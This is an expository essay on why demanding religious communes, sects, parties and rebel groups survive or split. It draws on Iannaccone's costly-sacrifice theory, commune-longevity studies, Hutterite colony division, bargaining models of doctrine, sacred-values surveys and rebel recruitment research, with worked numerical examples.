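The Hutterites have lived and farmed communally, with interruptions, since the sixteenth century, and they demand more of their members than most of the churches that have split. The economist Laurence Iannaccone gave the best-known explanation of how heavy demands might strengthen a group. Members of a church or commune together produce benefits such as worship, company and help in illness, and what each member gets depends on how much the others contribute. This tempts people to free ride, taking the benefits while contributing little. Leaders cannot easily tell who is sincere, so they cannot simply expel the free riders.

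Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that strange rules can indirectly solve the problem of members who live off the others. A costly requirement is a rule or sacrifice that puts off people of low commitment, such as a ban on alcohol or clothes that strangers stare at. The rule looks wasteful because nobody gains from the clothes themselves, but it drives those members away, and the people who stay can end up better off. Iannaccone assumes no special religious motive, only that people weigh costs against benefits.

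### How a wasteful rule can pay

Suppose a commune has ten members, each with ten spare hours a week. An hour kept for oneself is worth 1, and an hour given to the commune produces benefits worth 2, which all the members share equally. If five committed members give all their hours and five free riders give none, the shared benefits come to 100, or 10 each. The free riders also keep their own hours, so they end up with 20, while the committed members end up with 10, the same as if they had never joined.

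The commune now requires a strange style of dress. This makes a committed member worse off by 4, since most of his friends wear it too, but it makes a free rider worse off by 18, since most of his friends are outsiders who laugh at it.

| Situation | Committed member gets | Free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the commune | 10 | 10 |
| Ten members, no dress rule | 10 | 20 |
| Ten members, dress rule | 6 | 2 |
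| Five committed members, dress rule | 16 | 8.7 if he alone came back |

At first the rule makes everybody worse off. It benefits the five members who stay only once the free riders leave, because those five then share the same 100 that ten people shared before. A free rider would not come back, because he would get 8.7 in the group, less than the 10 he has outside.

The result depends on the dress being a greater burden for free riders than for committed members. The burden must be more than 16.7 for a free rider, to keep him out, and less than 10 for a committed member, to leave him better off. Only those who stay gain from the rule. The ten people had 150 between them before it and have 130 afterwards, counting what the former free riders get outside.

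Strict rules can also change how members behave. In the group of five, an hour given to the commune returns only 0.4 to the giver, so a selfish member would keep it. If the commune also bans drinking, cinemas and outside friendships, an hour kept may be worth only 0.3, so even a selfish member does better by giving it. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes a later article in which Iannaccone writes that strict churches make people "participate fully or not at all". The post adds that members of a strict church have invested a lot in it and would lose that investment by leaving, which discourages what Hirschman calls exit.

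Iannaccone and three colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory and described the experiment on Oxford University Press's blog (2013). Participants could keep money or put it into a group account, where it grew and the whole group shared it. They could also choose which group to join, and in the "high sacrifice" groups every dollar a person kept paid out only fifty-five cents. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the lower return on private money led members to contribute more. The participants shared no faith or history, so sacrifice can increase contributions without either. They also didn't have to live together, and nobody was born into a group.

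Ruffle and Sosis (2003) report in *Does It Pay To Pray* that Iannaccone, using American survey data from 1986 to 1990, found that members of stricter churches attended, gave and prayed more, after allowing for demographic differences. The data are self-reported and measure commitment, not how long a church lasts or whether it splits.

Too much strictness drives away people the group wants. *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, which draws on two American surveys, found that prohibitions affected a congregation's growth only when they suited the people it could hope to recruit. This fits the example, since a rule helps only if committed people find it easy to obey.

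Demands can also rise because membership has become more valuable. Ruffle and Sosis summarise work by the economist Eli Berman on Israel's Ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose strict observance gives them access to a network of charity and mutual insurance. State subsidies and deferment of military service made membership more attractive, including to half-hearted people, and the community's sacrifices grew until they used up most of the gain. Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel study in religious academies, outside the labour force, until an average age of 40, much later than those in other countries. In the example, the cost needed to keep out a free rider would rise from 16.7 to 21.7 if every member received a subsidy of 5. Demands can therefore rise without anyone competing for status, so rising demands are not always evidence of a purity spiral.

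### Which communes survived?

The American communes of the nineteenth century can be used to test whether strict groups last longer. Dozens began with similar hopes, and most failed within a few years. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 of them and counted as successful those that lasted at least 25 years, about a generation. The successful communes had more practices that bound members to the group, such as sharing income, worshipping together and giving up alcohol or sex. Kanter played down religion, but Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, point out that every successful commune in her sample was religious.

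*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews several weaknesses that later scholars found in Kanter's method. Andelson objected that she counted practices without asking how strong each one was, and that she classed a commune as celibate even if it had been celibate for only part of its existence. Hall reanalysed her data in 1988 and found that commitment grew from a common ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the long-lived communes were sects that had emigrated together from one region of Europe, like the German Inspirationists who founded the Amana colonies in Iowa. Their common language and family ties may explain some of the longevity that Kanter attributed to sacrifice.

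Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 communes that existed between 1776 and 1900 and found that 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, against 17% of the secular ones. If the risk was constant, about 4.5% of the religious communes and 16% of the secular ones would have dissolved each year. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found a similar pattern in 200 communes in 2000. Ruffle and Sosis describe the religious ones as two to four times more likely to survive in any given year. That can't be literally true, since even the secular communes survived most years, so it presumably means that the secular communes were two to four times as likely to fail.

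Neither of these comparisons separates the effect of religion from that of strictness, because religious communes may have demanded more of their members. To separate the two, Sosis and Bressler's *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003) used historical records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century communes imposed on their members. The rules included wearing uniform clothing, abstaining from alcohol, giving up possessions and limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more demanding requirements lasted longer, but there was no such relationship among secular communes.

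The result for secular communes does not fit well with Iannaccone's theory, which he intended to cover non-religious groups too, including fraternities, communes and political parties. If screening out free riders were the whole explanation, a secular commune that banned alcohol should also have gained from the ban.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer a possible reason, which Bader and colleagues summarise. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so they cannot find out during their lives that it won't come, while members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they have it. The same probably applies to particular rules. Someone who gives up alcohol because God forbids it has no reason to check whether the ban is working, but a member of a socialist commune may well ask what the ban has achieved.

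Revolutionary parties fall somewhere between the two. They demand as much as many sects do, and their reward may come after the members are dead, but they also make predictions about wars and strikes that events can refute. This may partly explain why heavy demands did not keep the Trotskyists together.

Long life may also have produced the rules, since a commune that survived for sixty years had more time to adopt requirements and left more documents for historians to find them in. If so, longer-lived secular communes should also have had more recorded requirements, but no such relationship appeared. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because so few secular communes lasted long enough for the bias to appear.

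### Religion, or age, size and land?

Bader and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had mostly compared religious with secular communes without asking how else they differed. They took 550 North American communes from a directory published in 1995 and looked for them five years later. Using published sources, the internet and letters to last known addresses, they traced 454, of which 85 had disbanded. Among those traced, 86% of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78% of the secular ones.

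They then estimated how each characteristic of a commune affected its odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving), holding the others constant. Three characteristics mattered. Owning all of its land multiplied a commune's odds by about 2.5, each additional year of age raised them by about 8%, and larger communes also did better. Bader and colleagues write that a 1% increase in membership raised the likelihood of survival by 60%, but this is a mistake. Their model uses the logarithm of membership, so the odds are 60% higher for a commune about 2.7 times as large, and about 39% higher for one twice as large.

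With these controls, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Bader and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had almost always reached the wrong answer.

Their figures do not support so strong a conclusion. The raw survival rates imply that religious communes' odds of surviving were about 1.8 times those of secular ones. With the controls, the estimate is much less certain but still about 1.5 times. Missing information also cut the sample from 454 communes to 233, few of which can have disbanded. With so few failures and nine variables, the analysis could easily miss an effect of this size.

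The controls can also hide part of religion's effect. Religious communes in the sample were about 3.5 years older on average, which by itself would raise their odds of survival by about 30%. If they were older because religion had kept them going, holding age constant removes some of that effect. The same could be true of size if religion helps communes recruit. Land works in the other direction, since only 37% of the religious communes owned all of their land, against almost 58% of the secular ones. Bader and colleagues recognise that religion may act indirectly through age and land, but they cannot tell from their data which came first.

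Bader and colleagues' sample leaves out many strict groups. The directory they used omitted traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, and about 700 communes had refused to be listed, some because they wanted neither publicity nor new members. Bader and colleagues also excluded one listed group, the Hutterian Brethren of Spokane, as an outlier because it claimed 40,000 members. They measured strictness by whether a commune had a joining fee, shared income and a rural location, and none of these had a significant effect. These measures are weak, because a commune can charge a fee and then let its members live as they like.

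Another problem is that nobody could trace 96 of the original 550 communes. Many had probably folded. If all of them had, a third of the 550 would have disappeared in five years, rather than the 19% estimated from the final sample. Nobody knows how many of the missing communes were religious.

The modern and nineteenth-century data still look quite different. The table converts the survival figures into yearly dissolution rates, again assuming a constant risk.

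| Communes | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| 1776–1900, first ten years of life (Stephan and Stephan) | 4.5% | 16% |
| Listed in 1995, following five years (Bader and colleagues) | 3.0% | 4.9% |

Most of the change is in the secular communes. One reason is that Stephan and Stephan asked whether communes reached their tenth year, while many communes in the 1995 directory were already years old and had survived the period when communes are most likely to fail. Secular communes may also have become more durable, perhaps because many now ask less of their members and promise less in return.

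Success can be measured by more than how long a community lasts. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 existing communities and found that the way a community makes decisions mattered more to its success than any other factor, including those that Kanter's work suggests. But they measured success with thirteen questions about members' satisfaction with how their community made decisions, so it isn't surprising that the decision-making method predicted the answers. Usually one person answered for each community.

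All of these studies count surviving communes, and none counts splits. Strictness could make a group both less likely to dissolve and more likely to split. There is some reason to think it does, because American denominations in the liberal federation had fewer schisms than others.

### Prayer and money on the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli settlement whose members hold property in common. In a traditional kibbutz, a dishwasher and an eye surgeon receive equal shares of the income, and the community pays for everybody's food, housing and electricity, so members have many opportunities to free ride. About 270 kibbutzim existed when Ruffle and Sosis did their research, and 16 of them were religious. Members of religious kibbutzim are modern Orthodox Jews, while secular kibbutzim are among the least religious parts of Israeli society. They are otherwise very similar, which makes them easier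 to compare than a monastery and a hippie commune.

Ruffle and Sosis had pairs of members from the same kibbutz play a game without knowing who their partner was. Each pair shared an envelope of 100 shekels, and each player could take money from it. If together they asked for more than 100, neither got anything. If they asked for less, the experimenters increased what was left by half and divided it equally. Two players who took nothing would get 75 each. But for each extra shekel a player took, he gained a quarter of a shekel and his partner lost three quarters, so a selfish player would take a lot.

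Men from religious kibbutzim cooperated more than women from the same kibbutzim. The most cooperative were the religious men who went to synagogue every day. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than the religious women. All the kibbutz groups, including the secular ones, cooperated more than city residents who played the same game.

Men and women belong to the same religious communities, but Judaism places the duty of praying together mainly on men. The difference in their results therefore suggests that shared public ritual matters more than belief alone. Ruffle and Sosis think that regular prayer signals commitment to the other worshippers and creates trust among them. They offer this as a reason why religious kibbutzim have done better economically than secular ones.

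The kibbutz experiment cannot show that prayer makes people cooperative, because men choose how often to attend. Those who attend every day may already be inclined to take less from a shared envelope. In *Scars for war*, Sosis and colleagues describe both the kibbutz and commune results as correlations, which is all that either data set supports.

Many kibbutzim responded to hardship by relaxing their rules. After inflation and debt hit them badly in the 1980s, some began charging households for electricity and travel, or stopped serving dinner in the communal hall. These kibbutzim survived but became less strict, so they would count as successes if success were measured only by survival.

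### Strict groups in a simulated population

Strict groups usually live among people who don't belong to any such group, and members can leave. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to show that a practice requiring sacrifice can persist in a whole population because people distrust words alone and believe those who make sacrifices for what they preach. Later researchers added separate groups to his model in a computer simulation.

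The simulation has 300 people and begins with 20 groups that demand a lot of their members. People meet repeatedly and become more or less inclined to join or leave a group. Meeting someone who lives by his declared beliefs makes that person's way of life more attractive, especially if he is charismatic. In the basic version, about 180 people belonged to demanding groups on average. Adding meetings with hostile outsiders raised the figure to about 240 and made it fluctuate less. The surviving groups most commonly combined high demands with a charismatic leader who lived by his declared beliefs.

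Real groups are likely to face the same pressures, but the simulation's numbers depend on the researchers' assumptions. Nobody in the simulation has children or dies, and leaders never lose their faith. When a group grows past 30 members, it automatically splits, and its most frustrated followers leave, led by the most charismatic among them. Because this rule is built in, the simulation cannot explain why groups split. It does show that the total membership of strict groups can stay fairly steady while individual groups split and disappear, so frequent splits need not mean that a movement is declining.

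### How the Hutterites divide

The Hutterites also divide when a colony becomes too large, but they do not leave the division to their most frustrated members. They are Anabaptists named after Jakob Hutter, whom the Austrian authorities burned in 1536. They have since given up common property twice and later restored it. About 1,250 of them moved from Russia to the Dakota Territory in the 1870s, but only about a third settled in colonies, while the rest took private farms. Cheap land in effect did the screening that Iannaccone describes. That third's descendants now number around 50,000, in some 500 colonies on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States.

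A Hutterite colony usually divides when it reaches between 120 and 150 people. For much of the twentieth century the Hutterites grew by about 4% a year, a rate at which a colony of 75 doubles in 17 or 18 years. Families are smaller now, so colonies divide less often. Before anyone moves, the parent colony buys land and builds houses and barns on it.

The members then divide into two lists, each with its own minister. The colony keeps households together and tries to balance the lists by number, age, sex and skill, so that neither farm ends up without a mechanic or with all the elderly. In the strictest form of the custom, every family packs its belongings and the colony draws lots at the last moment to decide which list will leave. In 1994, the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober compared this procedure to the way cells share out their genes when they divide. Some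 colonies let families choose between the lists instead. The two colonies also divide the livestock, machinery and debts so that both can make a living.

Drawing lots gives every family a reason to be fair, because a family that does not know where it will live wants both farms to be good. The balanced lists also stop people from sorting themselves by opinion. A Hutterite division sends people of every view to both farms, whereas in a schism those who agree with one another leave together. The makers of the lists can still separate two families who cannot stand each other, without either having to lose an argument first.

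Dividing a colony also creates jobs. A colony needs one steward to handle the money, one farm manager, and one person in charge of the cattle, however many adults it has. In a colony of 150, a growing number of capable men in their thirties have no such job, and a second colony doubles the number of jobs. This removes the grievance that Stern found among younger activists in Fatah. Free riding is also harder in a small colony, because everybody can see who is working.

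Hutterite property rules put members who leave without their colony's approval at a disadvantage. In the 1960s a Manitoba colony expelled a few members who had joined another church. They sued for a share of its property, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they had no right to one. Dissenters therefore cannot take a share of the farm with them, while families who leave in an approved division receive land, houses and machinery.

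Nearly all colonies divide in this way, so there is no group of similar colonies without the custom for comparison. There are good reasons to think the custom prevents schism, but nobody has measured how much it contributes compared with faith, kinship or the difficulty of leaving.

The Hutterite custom of dividing colonies that have grown too large has not prevented every schism. Hutterite colonies belong to three branches, and in 1992 the largest, the Schmiedeleut, split in two over the leadership of its senior elder, Jacob Kleinsasser. His critics objected to his financial dealings and to his ties with another communal group, the Bruderhof. Most colonies took one side or the other, and some divided internally in ways nobody had planned. The Hutterites had no procedure for choosing a branch's leader that both sides would accept.

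## Are values harder to bargain over than money?

When a Hutterite colony divides, its members can share out land, machinery and debts because anybody can count them. The Schmiedeleut had no such way to settle whether Jacob Kleinsasser was fit to lead. Still, many doctrinal disputes allow a compromise, and three people who care only about money can find it surprisingly hard to divide. The difference is therefore a weaker explanation than many people would expect for why believers would split when business partners would not.

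### A line of doctrine

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a group's possible doctrines lie on a line from 0, the most moderate, to 10, the strictest. The group adopts an official line L, and a member whose own view is x stays if

B − k|x − L| ≥ 0

B is the benefit a member gets from belonging, such as company, help and the sense of serving the cause. The distance between his view, x, and the official one, L, is |x − L|, and k is the intensity of his conviction, meaning how much each step of distance bothers him. If he leaves, he gets 0.

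A member therefore stays if L is within B/k of his view. To keep everybody, L must be within B/k of both the most moderate member's view and the strictest member's, which is possible only if those two views are at most 2B/k apart. Everyone in between can tolerate any line that both of these members can tolerate.

Suppose three members are at 0, 4 and 10, with B = 5 and k = 1. The limit 2B/k is 10, exactly the distance between the outer two, so only the line 5 keeps all three. But the line 4 beats every alternative in a majority vote, because the members at 0 and 4 would vote against anything higher and those at 4 and 10 against anything lower. At 4, the member at 10 is 1 short of what he needs to stay, so he leaves unless somebody pays him 1.

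| Arrangement | Member at 0 | Member at 4 | Member at 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Line 4, no payment | 1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Line 4, member at 4 pays 1 to member at 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

With the payment, the member at 0 does better than under the compromise line, and nobody does worse. A group that can make side payments may not need to water down its doctrine.

If k doubles to 2, the limit falls to 5, and no line can keep members who are 10 apart unless B doubles as well. Payments can't help either. Under the line 4, the three members would get −3, 5 and −7, so the one with 5 to spare can't cover the 10 that the other two need. In this example, the group can stay together without payments while the strength of conviction, k, is at most 1, and with payments up to k = 1.5, where the total gain reaches zero.

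It also matters who holds the strong convictions. If only the member at 10 has k = 2, he needs a line of at least 7.5 while the member at 0 needs one of at most 5, so the group cannot stay united without payments. If only the member at 4 has k = 2, a line at 5 still keeps everyone in the group.

In the model, people leave one by one. Those who leave in a schism must also pay for a new organisation, which changes the bargaining.

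### When the rebels must pay their own way

Le Breton and Weber (2003), in *The Art of Making Everybody Happy*, analysed this problem for a country whose regions might secede. In their model, citizens also lie on a line, and each dislikes government policy that is far from their own position. But running a government has a fixed cost, and a region that secedes must pay all of it.

The same reasoning applies to a party. Suppose 100 members have views spread evenly from 0 to 10, each step between a member's view and the party line is as bad for that member as losing 1 unit of money, and a newspaper and office cost 130 however many people share them. If the party line is 5, the average member is 2.5 steps away, so the total burden is 250 from distance plus 130 in expenses, or 380. Two parties of 50, with lines at 2.5 and 7.5, would have a total burden of 125 from distance plus 260 in expenses,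 or 385. One party is slightly better for the members overall.

The party may still split. If everyone pays equal dues of 1.3, the 40 members between 0 and 4 bear a total burden of 172, counting distance and money together. In their own party, with its line at 2, they would bear only 170, so they gain by leaving even though the 100 members as a whole lose. If the party instead sets dues so that everyone bears exactly 3.8, the 70 members nearest the centre bear 266 but would bear only 252.5 in their own party, so they have a reason to leave.

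Le Breton and Weber prove that, under fairly general assumptions, some scheme of payments between these extremes prevents any secession if unity is worth having. When views are spread evenly, the scheme compensates people for half their distance from the centre. In the example, a member at the centre would pay 2.55 and one at either end 0.05, and neither the 40 nor the 70 would gain by leaving.

Poverty can hold a party together, because rebels also need money to organise. In an earlier model by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, everyone must pay the same, including those who secede. If views are spread evenly, no region wants to leave a country that is efficient as it stands. In the party above, the member at 4 would refuse to join the other 39, because equal dues of 3.25 and a distance of 2 would give him a total cost of 5.25, compared with 2.3 if he stayed. Le Breton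 and Weber add that this protection fails when views are sufficiently polarised, as they usually are when a sect is quarrelling.

### Three thieves and a majority vote

So far, money has only helped, but it can also make a stable agreement impossible. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat care only about money and must divide 100 by majority vote. Ann and Ben can reject equal shares and vote for 50 each, leaving Cat with nothing. Cat can then offer Ann 60 and keep 40, which is better for both of them. Ben can respond by offering Cat an even split. This can go on forever, because in any division somebody has a positive share, and the other two can vote to take it and divide it between themselves.

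Majority preferences can also cycle when no money is involved. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, explains how this happens when one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and the third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

But a cycle gives losers a reason to stay and keep bargaining. Cat loses today, but she has a good chance of being in tomorrow's majority. Miller remarks that the lack of one fixed majority may make majority rule less troublesome. The member at 10 on the line of doctrine can't expect to join a later majority, because the same two people will outvote him every time. A group that votes on money is likely to have shifting alliances and a lot of mistrust, while one that votes on a single doctrinal question is likely to have a settled answer and a permanent minority.

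Most committed groups argue about more than one question, and then cycles can return. Miller gives an example with two issues, which could be whether a party should contest elections and whether it should ban alcohol. One member wants both policies. A second wants elections but objects above all to the ban. A third wants the ban but objects above all to elections. Each policy has majority support, but the second and third members would rather have neither than both, so together they can vote down the combined programme. Two members would then prefer the ban alone to neither policy, two would prefer elections alone to the ban alone, and two would prefer both policies to elections alone, which returns the party to the programme it started with. A group with several doctrines may be less predictable than one with a single creed, but it also has fewer permanent losers.

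Thieves can avoid the cycle if each of them is indispensable. If Ann drives, Ben opens safes and only Cat knows where the money is, then Ann and Ben gain nothing by excluding her. Partial dependence can be enough. Suppose all three earn 100 together, and any two could earn V without the third. No pair gains by leaving if every pair already receives at least V. Each person belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' shares add up to 200, and every pair can receive V only if V is at most two thirds of 100. If any two could earn 80 without the third, some pair would always do better by leaving.

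Partners in a lawful firm have an easier remedy. They can sign an enforceable contract that fixes their shares and requires everyone's consent to change them. Thieves and underground parties cannot go to court to enforce such an agreement.

A fixed procedure that makes one vote final would also end the cycle. *The Condorcet paradox revisited* analyses bargaining in which one of three players is chosen at random to make a proposal, which passes if one other player agrees. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random. The economists David Baron and John Ferejohn used this procedure in 1989 to study the division of a surplus. If each player is equally likely to be chosen and delay costs nothing, each can expect about 33 by waiting. The proposer therefore offers one of the others slightly more than that and keeps almost 67, while the third gets nothing. The division is unequal, but it holds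 as long as nobody reopens the vote.

Fear of being removed next may hold a group together when nobody can enforce agreements. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) found that under simple majority rule a ruling group of three can hold together without contracts, while a group of two generally can't. In their model, a more powerful coalition can permanently remove any ruler. If three rulers have power 3, 4 and 5, the two strongest could remove the weakest, but the ruler with 5 could then remove the one with 4, who therefore refuses to take part. Every other pair faces the same problem. If a ruler with power 6 joins them, the original three can safely remove him, since they outweigh him and are stable afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues predict that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. Their model doesn't include loyalty or belief,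 so self-interest can produce unity, but that unity depends on the exact balance of power.

Laboratory groups with only material stakes also break up. *From Fault Line to Group Fission* proposed that a serious conflict splits a group along existing subgroup boundaries. Three of the four studies in a related thesis, *Free-riders, faultlines, and fissions* (2005), supported a two-stage version of this, in which a dispute over members who took more than they gave started the break-up and the existing subgroups determined who left with whom. A quarrel over contributions can therefore turn into a division between kinds of people.

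### Offers that make things worse

In the line-of-doctrine model, money can make up for an unwelcome doctrine. Psychologists and anthropologists who study sacred values doubt this. They define a sacred value as one that people refuse to trade for any material benefit, however large, so that an offer to buy it is an insult.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea in surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Everybody opposed the concessions they were asked about, but some opposed them absolutely, saying that no benefit to their people could justify them. 46% of the settlers were absolutely opposed to giving up land. 54% of the students were absolutely opposed to compromise on both Jerusalem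 and the Palestinian refugees' right to return to their former homes, and roughly four fifths of the refugees were absolutely opposed to compromise on the right of return.

Ginges and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. The basic version required a painful concession, such as giving up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Another version added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year from Israel to every Palestinian family for ten years. In the last version, the other side gave up something sacred of its own, for instance by formally renouncing its claimed sacred right to the West Bank.

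The money reduced opposition among people without an absolute objection, as an economist would expect. Among the absolutists, it increased anger and support for violent resistance to the deal. The settlers followed the same pattern when the offer was for the United States to pay Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years.

The symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' opposition. They cut the odds that a student would express intense anger by about half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by about three quarters. Among refugees, they roughly halved the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack. These concessions added little of practical value. In one of the settlers' deals, for example, Palestinians would renounce the right of return, but Israel would already admit no refugees under the basic version. Participants also did not think the gesture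 made the deal more likely to bring peace. Ginges and Atran later described people in this position as acting "in terms of principles rather than prospects".

In the model, a payment p raises the value of staying by p for an ordinary member and lowers it by p for an absolutist. The payment of 1 that would have kept the member at 10 therefore makes him leave if he is an absolutist.

Researchers had earlier suspected that such values were only "pseudosacred", because students in experiments who professed absolute commitments seemed able to give them up once the stakes were high enough. Ginges and colleagues studied people who were in a real dispute and had a great deal to lose, which is a good but incomplete answer to this objection. The deals were still hypothetical, so refusing one had no consequences and could partly have been a display for one's own side or a bargaining position. Several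 of the statistical tests checked for an effect only in the predicted direction, which makes one easier to find. Even so, on one measure, the effect of a symbolic concession on settlers' support for violence fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Atran later reported in a 2018 essay for Library of Social Science that the backfire also appeared among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Leaders seem to think in similar terms. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on interviews with leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute as well as surveys of the public. In a 2006 interview quoted by Ginges and colleagues, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return.

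These are all conflicts between enemies. A dispute inside a sect differs in at least one important way, because money from a comrade may look like help rather than a bribe. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review from the same line of research, warns that paying committed fighters to give up could backfire, but it also says that competition for power and resources within groups may involve much ordinary calculation. The Church of England paid priests who resigned over women's ordination, and as far as the record shows, the payments caused no comparable outrage among those who took them. That fits the theory, since the priests did not have to give up their objection to be paid. Paying them to vote for women's ordination might have caused much more anger.

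### Attachment to the cause and attachment to the group

Michelle Dugas studied group splits more directly in her doctoral work at the University of Maryland, *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms*. She ran six studies of what makes people support breaking from a moderate group to join a more extreme one. Three pilot studies linked commitment to a goal with support for a split, and the other three tested what else affects that support.

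Commitment to the goal again increased the wish to leave and pursue the goal by more extreme means, but identification with the parent group reduced it. The two effects were independent, so a person could be strongly committed to the goal and also identify strongly with the group. In the next study, commitment had less influence when people thought the parent group was open to compromise. The last study also varied how effective the splinter group seemed likely to be, and found that the effects of commitment, identification and the splinter's prospects each depended on the other two.

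These findings fit the line-of-doctrine model well. Commitment resembles k, identification is a large part of B, and openness to compromise is a belief that L may still move. The model left out the splinter's prospects by assuming that a member who leaves gets 0. If a promising rival would give a member with B = 5 and k = 1 a payoff of 3, he stays only if he is within 2 steps of the official line, instead of 5.

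The studies measured support for a split, though, and few supporters have to organise one. Dugas also began from the common view that splinter groups are more violent and extreme than their parents. Kaitlyn Robinson and Iris Malone found that militant splinters tend to be less violent, according to *Splinter groups less violent than parent organizations* (2023), a summary from NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre. Dugas's results concern why people would join an extreme splinter, so this finding doesn't contradict them. But in many real splits, people apparently leave because the parent group has gone too far for them.

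### Which values hold a group together?

Strong belief unites a group only when members hold nearly the same view, or when belonging to the group is part of what they believe in. A Hutterite believes God requires living in a colony with shared property, so stronger faith raises the benefit of belonging along with the cost of disagreement. A Leninist sees the party as a means of making a revolution, so if he decides it no longer works, his convictions give him a reason to build another. Demanding requirements can also raise the benefit of belonging, by driving away members who live off the others, but in the model they help only if they raise B/k enough to cover the remaining differences.

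When members refuse to trade their values for money, the group is better protected against outsiders. A rival can hire away a mercenary by offering higher pay, but the same offer may make a believer more loyal. Inside the group, this refusal is a weakness when members disagree, because leaders can't buy their consent either. No payment will keep two absolutists with different views in the same organisation, though two who share a view are hard to separate.

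Goals that need large numbers favour unity for a more practical reason. A strike can fail if half the workers form their own union, and a splinter group of 40 members has to pay the full cost of its own newspaper. Groups that mainly explain the world have less of this protection against splitting, because their members may believe that a dozen people can do it as well as a thousand.

Agreement on the main cause may also hide differences about what members would find unforgivable. *Ideological asymmetries in morality predict schism intentions* (2023) reports four studies, with 1,614 participants, that tested whether liberals are more inclined to split after a violation of care or fairness, and conservatives after a violation of loyalty, authority or purity. The first two studies supported this partly and the last two fully. Two people can therefore agree on a party's whole programme and still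 react differently when its leaders mistreat a member or tolerate disobedience. Reading the programme would not reveal that difference in advance, and a small change to the party's official position would not settle it.

Symbolic concessions are the least expensive remedy, since even a sect with no money can apologise or acknowledge that the minority's view is honourable. They may be harder to make inside a sect than between nations. An Israeli prime minister who apologised for 1948 would still hold office by election, but a sect leader owes his position to his reading of the doctrine, so admitting he wronged dissenters over it would give them an argument for replacing him.

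## Do groups recruited by belief hold together better than groups recruited by pay?

Rebel armies are easier to compare than a sect and a firm, which differ in almost everything, not only in why people join. All rebel armies need people who will risk their lives and obey orders out of their commanders' sight, but some attract recruits with wages and loot and others with a cause. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein gave the standard account of the difference in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) and his book *Inside Rebellion* (2007). He argued that money can harm rebel groups by attracting people who care little whether the rebellion succeeds.

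### Why money attracts opportunists

A rebel leader can't see which volunteers are committed, just as a church can't see who is sincere. A group with diamonds, drug revenue or a rich patron can pay its recruits immediately. A group without them can only promise rewards after victory, such as land or a better government, which appeal mainly to people who believe in the cause and are willing to wait. Poverty therefore screens out less committed recruits, much as a demanding membership requirement does.

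Suppose recruits rate the danger and hardship of joining at 5. A believer values the promised victory at 8, and an opportunist values it at 2. Without pay, only the believer joins. If the group pays everybody 4, joining is worth 12 to the believer and 6 to the opportunist, so both join and the leader can't tell them apart. When the fighting gets worse and the danger and hardship rise to 7, the opportunist leaves and the believer stays. In this example, pay harms the group only by attracting opportunists, who in Weinstein's account rob civilians, disobey orders and desert.

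*Inside Rebellion* (2007) compares two branches of the Shining Path, a Maoist party that began a war against the Peruvian state in 1980. In the poor highlands of Ayacucho, where the war started, the party had little to offer except its doctrine. In the Upper Huallaga valley, its regional committee taxed the coca trade and attracted people who wanted the money. Discipline was worse in the Huallaga committee. The comparison is useful because both branches taught the same doctrine, but the valley was also a frontier full of recent migrants, who may have been harder to organise.

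Research on individual fighters mostly supports Weinstein. Ben Oppenheim and colleagues found in 2015 that Colombian fighters who joined for material reasons were more likely to desert or change sides than those who joined for ideological ones. But the ideological recruits were especially likely to leave if their group abandoned its original goals.

When a group changes its ideological line, the change affects every believer at the same time, so those who think the leadership has betrayed the cause can find one another and leave together. Fighters who leave for better pay usually go one by one. Unpaid wages can also unite people, however. The Spanish army in the Netherlands mutinied dozens of times in the decades after 1572, mostly over arrears of pay. The mutineers elected their own leaders and occupied a town, but they usually returned to service once the crown had paid them, because they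 had no other reason to stay apart.

### A test across 232 rebel groups

In *Recruiting Rebels*, Soules (2023) introduced the first large dataset on how rebel groups recruited. It covers 232 groups active at some point between 1989 and 2011. Each group has a score from 0, if it recruited entirely with material incentives, to 4, if it relied entirely on ideological appeals. The scores involve some judgement, and each group has only one, although a group's methods may change during a war.

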